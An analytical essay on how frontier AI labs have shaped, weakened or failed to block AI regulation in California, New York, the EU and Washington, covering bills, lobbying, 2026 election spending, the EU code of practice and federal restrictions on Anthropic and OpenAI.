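The first big test of the labs' influence came in California, where most of them are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Later versions of the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no released model had clearly passed at the time.

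A developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan before training began and be able to shut the model down completely. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

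OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI rather than the states. Meta and others feared that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be liable for how other people used them. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, some of whom were contradicting their employers.

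Anthropic took a position between the two. In July it wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It mainly asked that the state hold a company responsible if its poor precautions led to a catastrophe, rather than police precautions before anything had gone wrong. It also wanted the proposed new state agency removed from the bill.

In August Wiener amended the bill to make much of this change. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek penalties for careless practices only if they had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The amendments also removed the proposed new agency and the criminal penalty for lying to it, and required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. Other critics had asked for some of the same changes,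 so Anthropic was probably not solely responsible for them. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Despite that lukewarm endorsement and wide margins in both houses, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill targeted the largest models, although smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security".

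Taken literally, Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models means that it did too little, which was not what OpenAI, Google and Meta had been saying. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models, so his main stated objection can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The bills differed more in how much they demanded of developers, and Newsom had written in his veto message about California's leading position in the industry. The labs gave him a respectable case for the veto, but that doesn't show that they caused it, since a governor with national ambitions had his own reasons to protect a large source of jobs and taxes.

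### SB 53 and what it left out

Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
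|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

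An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. The remaining provisions largely made the labs' existing practices compulsory, requiring them to follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This counts against Dickinson's worry about incumbents, because start-ups escape most of the burden.

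Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. No other leading lab endorsed it as clearly. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a comparable federal agreement. Meta announced the same month that it would fund a super PAC in California, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Both companies spoke politely of the bill after it became law.

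OpenAI also clashed with one of the bill's sponsors, the advocacy group Encode. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him during the debate and demanded his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was funding its critics. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small organisation would be less willing to sponsor another bill if it expected legal costs.

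Anthropic's endorsement let Wiener answer the claim that no frontier developer could accept the law. But the experts' report had already given Newsom political cover, and the bill required little that was new. In the five-lab example, if a disclosure law made each lab slightly more careful, so that its risk fell from 10% to 9%, the total risk would fall by 3.4 points, from 41% to 37.6%. One lab lowers the total by 5.2 points if it cuts its own risk to 2%. Even a lab that was solely responsible for such a law would therefore have reduced the total risk less than by cutting its own, unless the law later became the basis for a stronger one.

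### New York, Illinois and California in 2026

New York's RAISE Act was weakened after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill, led by Assembly member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90%, and made much of the text resemble California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version while calling for a federal law.

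Labs can comply with matching laws more easily than conflicting ones, so some of this was probably a preference for uniform laws rather than weak ones. It still made California's compromise the standard for New York. In 2026, Illinois legislators took up the idea in SB 315. A third law with the same content would add little to the labs' duties, but a stricter one could matter far beyond Illinois, because a lab is unlikely to build a separate model for a single state.

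The labs' general positions still differed. Anthropic supported state efforts such as those in New York and California, while OpenAI thought regulation should be solely federal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Congress's attempts to override state laws explain why both camps cared so much about who sat in it.

In California, OpenAI tried to write a rule itself by filing a ballot measure on chatbots to compete with one proposed by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In January 2026 the two announced that they would combine their proposals into a single measure, which included age checks and independent safety audits. A company that can afford to put its own text before voters has strong leverage in negotiations. OpenAI used that leverage on child safety, where parents were already demanding action, and not on the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 had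 addressed.

### The 2026 election money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz. It wanted a single national framework that regulated AI lightly. Public First began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. OpenAI and Anthropic stressed that they were independent of these groups, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

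Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a related non-profit, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for other advocacy can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's $40 million contribution equals about 0.03% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September.

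The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First's is its own figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

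In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted only $79 million from AI super PACs by November 3. Her tracker covers independent spending reported to the Federal Election Commission, which probably explains much of the gap.

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June, even though his side in the AI fight spent nearly twice as much as the other. The two networks spent about 42% of their primary money on that race, by Sledge's figures. Leading the Future did not celebrate, though it could have claimed to have punished a legislator for regulating AI. Calvin took its silence to mean that it knew it had not caused the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin is partisan, and the group may simply have wanted to avoid more attention.

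OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. Leading the Future then spent modestly on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

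The largest late exception was South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to rescue the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Public First was more successful with politicians who wrote state AI legislation. Wiener won a seat in the House after the group gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat, unseating a Republican. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a seat in the Utah senate. But Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

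### How much the money changed

A super PAC can buy some goodwill and an impressive record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, so its win rate is a poor guide to its influence on elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

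Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning with or without its help, and one underdog whose chance it raises from 40% to 55%. It can expect to win 97% of its races, but its spending adds only 0.15 of a seat on average. Leading the Future's spending may have had a similarly small effect despite its 85% win rate, and Public First's could have had a larger effect despite its 59% win rate.

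The November results are also unusually weak evidence about the effect of campaign spending. In The New Republic's *Transcript*, the political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach described a national Democratic wave larger than anyone had predicted, so Graham might have lost and Rutinel might have won regardless of how much money supported them. Most of the groups' advertisements did not mention AI, so voters usually could not judge the groups' views on it. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, which helps candidates who promise regulation regardless of who pays for their advertising.

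The best evidence that money can sway elections comes from less visible contests. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports that Ada Briceño, a labour leader running for the California Assembly, was well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own polling in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño lost in the primary, and Pulido went on to win the seat. She has a reason to blame the money, but few voters know much about state assembly candidates, so advertising can more easily change their minds.

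Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races, and at least nine of the moderate Democrats they favoured won seats in the legislature. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million of that. The group says it does not advocate for any particular issue, and the winners it backed may disagree about AI. But these legislators will vote on the successors to SB 53, so a lab that wants weaker state laws would probably get more from spending on their races than on another safe seat in Congress.

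Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee their support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. He then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

The spending might influence legislators more through fear than through gratitude. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a bill, and such decisions will go uncounted. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress rested on this fear and that the industry's expensive defeats have reduced it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress now fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. That is plausible after November, but a member in a safe seat still has more to fear from a primary, where the groups spent most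 heavily, than from a general election.

### Blocking rules and obtaining them

The record in the states mostly supports the idea that labs block or weaken rules more reliably than they get them passed. SB 1047 failed after three leading labs opposed it. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky models. Anthropic, the lab most willing to accept regulation, got the laws it endorsed only after legislators removed the provisions that would have constrained it most. No lab has yet obtained a state frontier safety law much stricter than the practices it already followed.

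American institutions make bills easier to block than to pass. A bill has to survive committees, two chambers and a governor or president, and an opponent needs to win at only one of those points. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point about Congress after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Other evidence suggests that the industry's influence is limited. SB 53 passed despite opposition from industry associations. Bores's bill became law before his defeat, despite the hostility of some very rich investors. Labs that wanted no state regulation now have to comply with it in the two states that matter most to the industry. Governors made the decisive cuts in two of the three cases, and jobs and party politics may have influenced them as much as lobbying did.

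Three bills are too few to establish a rate, and the sample overstates how often bills succeed because it omits proposals that failed with little notice. The evidence that labs can weaken bills is stronger than the evidence that they can block them. Labs have not been able to stop modest transparency laws, but nobody has passed a demanding law over most labs' objections.

This gives a leader who wants strict rules a fairly cheap option, which is to stop opposing them and persuade other labs to do the same. Newsom might still have vetoed SB 1047 if OpenAI, Google and Meta had stayed neutral, but he would have had a harder time justifying the veto. The labs could even campaign together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, American antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government jointly, including for a rule that would slow them all down.

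## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires more of the labs than any American state law. It came into force on August 1, 2024, and applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. AI companies lobbied over the Act for years before it passed and have kept lobbying since, so it is a good test of how much they can change a binding law.

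### What the Act requires of model makers

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. It separately regulates general-purpose models, which labs build and other companies adapt for many uses. During the negotiations, officials often used the term "foundation models" for the most powerful general-purpose models.

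Under the Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

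| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems built into products, originally due in August 2027 |

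The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a model maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with €50 billion in revenue could therefore owe up to €1.5 billion, whereas the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators then considered treating such models as high-risk. OpenAI's staff met Commission officials in June 2022 to object, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page paper with detailed requests, according to documents Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

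| OpenAI's request | What the 2024 law says |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | They are not high-risk by default, but their makers have separate duties |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | The amendment is gone, and the law requires labelling instead |
| Exempt minor tasks in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks are mostly exempt |
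| Allow quick safety updates without a new assessment | A major change to a high-risk system needs a new assessment unless its maker planned the change in the first one |

OpenAI got most of what it asked for, but Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky task, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Legislators also had their own reasons to agree, since a model that writes both poems and job advertisements does not fit a list of risky uses. In March 2023, when Parliament's negotiators proposed putting ChatGPT-like systems on the high-risk list, the conservative member Axel Voss replied that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

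The companies were less successful on the larger question of whether model makers should have any duties. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it hard to argue that only its users needed rules. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the threat. In June Parliament voted for direct duties on the makers of foundation models. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported treating foundation models as a separate category. It may have sincerely preferred this, but by then the likely alternative was putting them on the high-risk list.

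### The attempt to exempt foundation models

After Parliament's vote, its negotiators had to agree on a text with the 27 national governments. Companies turned their attention to those governments and to the Commission. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders that year. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the three institutions' drafts. Microsoft was already responding to a plan to divide models into several tiers days before the press reported it.

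By these figures, companies had much better access, but the most effective opposition came from Mistral AI, a French start-up with only about 18 employees, founded in May 2023. Its co-founding adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, wrote that the rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. France wanted a national rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had similar hopes for its start-up Aleph Alpha.

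On November 9, 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of government negotiators. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation", under which companies would follow codes of conduct and publish technical descriptions of their models, with no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023). The paper proposed that the law regulate the uses of AI and not the models themselves, according to Agence Europe.

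The three governments did not get this exemption. In December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties backed by fines, and Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. But parts of the compromise resemble the joint paper. Fines on model makers started a year after the duties, and companies could use a voluntary code to show that they complied. The heaviest duties applied only above the computing threshold, which Mistral's models had not reached at the time. Open models, Mistral's speciality, were exempt from some of the documentation rules.

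Whether the companies won depends on which proposal the final law is compared with. Parliament's version would have required the maker of every foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks, while the final law requires this only for the largest models. Corporate Europe Observatory compares the law with Parliament's version and concludes that lobbying gutted the rules. But the law is stricter than what the joint paper proposed, and it goes even further beyond the Commission's 2021 proposal. A lab that had hoped for no rules on models would compare the law with the 2021 proposal and consider it a defeat.

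Mistral probably had more leverage than any other company in this dispute, because it spent little and three large governments adopted a position close to its own. It could not have done this alone, because its argument depended on those governments already wanting a domestic AI industry. An American lab could not have made the same argument. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered some members of Parliament who had heard it argue for European independence.

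In 2023, Microsoft asked negotiators to exempt foundation models that are not on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research and development before it markets them. Microsoft may not have caused this, since European product law usually applies when a company starts selling something. Under this definition, a lab that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one might avoid many of the Act's duties. Many lab leaders worry most about this kind of recursive self-improvement, but no lab is known to have campaigned to close the gap.

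### Drafting the code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how a lab should test a model or how much risk it should accept. It leaves this to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the code, and about 1,000 people took part in the consultations.

Because the code was voluntary, companies could threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would refuse unless the text changed a lot, and Google also expressed doubts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, quotes one civil society participant as saying that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. The American government added to the pressure by opposing the code in a letter in April 2025. The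 experts missed their May 2 deadline, and the Commission published the final text on July 10.

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft of the code with the third, from March 2025, and found that many obligations had become commitments to make "reasonable efforts". The final text favoured the companies more than the third draft did on some points and less on others.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
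|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that every signatory must assess | A risk to consider in some cases | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No specific measure |
| Models that reproduce protected works | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of service |

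The change on discrimination is the best evidence of company influence. Google and Microsoft had asked for it in identical words in confidential papers to governments, and the third draft made it. But the experts might have reached the same result by reading the law closely, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. Eight current and former members of Parliament rejected that kind of reading and wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", as quoted by ANSA (2025).

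The four risks that signatories must still assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, which the industry had resisted. A company can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. So lobbying weakened protections for authors and for people who face discrimination more than it weakened the rules against catastrophe. The labs had less to lose on catastrophic risk because their own safety frameworks already covered much of it.

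### The complaint about privileged access

The two campaign groups complained mainly about how the experts consulted people. Model makers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the campaign groups' sources, never received the minutes. At the general meetings, these organisations submitted questions through an app and could otherwise respond only with emojis. They did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

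The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that everyone involved had an equal chance to contribute through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the workshops that only model makers could attend. A better defence is that the Act expressly allows officials to invite model makers to help draw up codes and gives other groups a supporting role. The drafters also needed information that the makers had about their models. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. But when the code came out, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

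A second complaint concerned the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract to promote Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. Christoph Demmke, an expert on public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. The consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. This gave them some influence over what the experts read, but they had much less influence over the text than the experts did.

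The code can also require less than the law does. A member of Parliament complained that the Act requires makers to keep energy data that the code sometimes lets them omit. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into this in February 2026, according to its *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, a concession on one detail is hard to undo once it has approved the code.

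### Who signed and who refused

On August 1, 2025, the European Commission announced 26 early signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories by September 2026, still including all of these companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

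Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must prove its compliance without relying on the code. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This difference has yet to show in practice. The Commission could not fine model makers until August 2026, and it is not known to have fined any, including Meta, under these rules since.

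Meta's refusal shows the limits of threatening not to sign. Before July 2025, the largest labs could have made the code fail by jointly refusing to sign it, so the drafters had a reason to compromise. Once its rivals had signed, Meta's refusal did little harm to the code and left the company to deal with the regulator alone.

### The 2026 postponement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. Parliament approved the AI part on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The AI part took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. It gave stand-alone systems 16 more months to comply and systems built into products 12 more.

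Technology companies had asked for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, that wanted at least 12 months between the publication of technical standards and the date the duties took effect. Meta wanted the Commission to pause the whole Act. According to the same publication, the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

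Many others also asked for a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In July more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at the time. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had become the basis of EU economic policy, repeated the request in September. The European bodies that write technical standards had also fallen far behind schedule, so companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties without knowing exactly how.

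Governments' worries about competitiveness probably mattered more than the labs' lobbying. National leaders had called for action on Draghi's report in October 2024, and the AI changes belong to a series of ten packages that also cover farming, defence and chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. AI companies are very unlikely to have caused such a broad effort. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pressed for and won an exemption for machinery, a major German industry.

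The content of the omnibus supports the same conclusion. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier labs, despite Meta's request. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Commission's AI Office still gained its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026. The trade associations didn't get quite what they wanted either. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, which will apply even if the standards are late again.

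The omnibus was meant to lighten the industry's burden, but it also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after a scandal over such images made with xAI's Grok, so one lab's conduct led to a new prohibition for the whole industry.

### Why companies could change the law but not stop it

Lobbying had the most effect on points that few people were watching. Companies helped narrow the list of high-risk uses, soften the copyright rules and move discrimination out of the mandatory risks. They failed when they challenged the law openly, as when Altman threatened to leave the EU and Meta asked for a pause. This fits the finding from the United States that business does best on obscure rules.

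The labs also had a weaker position in Brussels than in Washington. The Commission had proposed the law before most labs had a presence in Brussels, and after ChatGPT no large party wanted to be blamed for having no rules. Three of the largest member states together could not remove the duties on model makers. A lab that left the market would have lost hundreds of millions of potential customers, so nobody believed the threat for long.

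The European record is fairly encouraging for a lab leader who wants binding rules. Europe passed a stricter law than any American state, even though no lab strongly supported it. If a lab had argued in 2023 for keeping the broader duties in Parliament's version, it would have undercut the claim that no developer could operate under them. The lab would have given up little, since its rivals would have faced the same rules.

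### Effects outside Europe

Companies often apply European rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two, and other governments sometimes copy the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Frontier models seem well suited to it because a lab trains each model once for the whole world. If European law leads the lab to find and fix a dangerous capability, users everywhere benefit.

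A lab can also respond by keeping a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for handling both images and text there, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about privacy law, but a lab could respond to the AI Act in the same way and still release the product unchanged elsewhere.

So far there is little evidence that the Act has changed what labs do outside the EU. The leading American signatories already had safety frameworks before the code existed. The code may have improved the contents of those frameworks, but this is hard to check because signatories send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and need not publish them in full. California's SB 53 imposes similar requirements and took effect only months after the European duties, which makes the Act's influence even harder to isolate.

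The clearest example of European rules influencing another government's came from OpenAI, which asked California to accept signing the European code as compliance with the state's own law. OpenAI was using European rules to argue against further duties at home. A lab delaying a release worldwide, or retraining a model, because of something the AI Office found would be stronger evidence of a Brussels effect, but no such case is publicly known.

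## The labs and the American federal government

In June 2026, American officials forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, without relying on a law written for AI. The federal government can restrict what labs export and stop buying from them. European regulators, by comparison, are not known to have made any lab withdraw a model. But the labs also have influence in Washington, because they know more about the technology than officials do and their lobbyists have shaped several federal decisions.

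### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

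In October 2023 Biden also ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on the day he took office in January 2025. The voluntary commitments never had legal force, so they still mattered only if the companies chose to keep them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues broke each commitment into specific requirements and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

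These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company might guard its weights well without describing how. But a government relying on the promise would also have had difficulty telling whether the companies were keeping it, since they never agreed to show that they were.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude.

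In late February Hegseth set a deadline and threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies' production for national defence. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

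The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The laws behind it let the government exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. Officials had previously used such powers against foreign companies.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These interim rulings let Anthropic keep working with civilian agencies but left it shut out of Pentagon contracts.

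OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it included the same two limits, although it also allowed use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon therefore lost a supplier but kept access to frontier AI, which is consistent with the argument about rivals. Anthropic's stand may still have improved OpenAI's terms, because it had made those two uses a public issue.

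The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, but the company told the court that the label could cost it billions in revenue. Few labs could take that risk in a dispute over contract terms. If higher courts uphold the California ruling, the next lab that objects will face less risk.

### The review order and the June restrictions

The administration had opposed federal safety reviews until Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. In May 2026 officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models. Trump put off signing it after industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, objected, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026). The version he signed on June 2 cut the review to 30 days.

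Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. One lab's disclosure had helped persuade a reluctant government to review models, and other people in the industry later helped cut the review period by two-thirds. The second effect is easier to trace because the two drafts can be compared.

Within weeks, officials went beyond the order. The Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes this as a shutdown of international access to Mythos and Fable. The White House then reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, apparently without a formal order.

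Congress wrote the export laws to keep technology with military uses away from adversaries. The laws cover software, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But the Commerce Department had traditionally held that letting a customer use software over the internet does not count as exporting it, so Anthropic might have had grounds to challenge the restriction. It negotiated instead, and officials lifted both restrictions within weeks.

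Even brief restrictions like these show how quickly the government can act. Officials delayed two competing labs in one summer, and neither lab could use the risk that its rival would continue as a reason to continue itself. Officials can also repeat the threat, whereas a lab uses up some of its lead each time it pauses.

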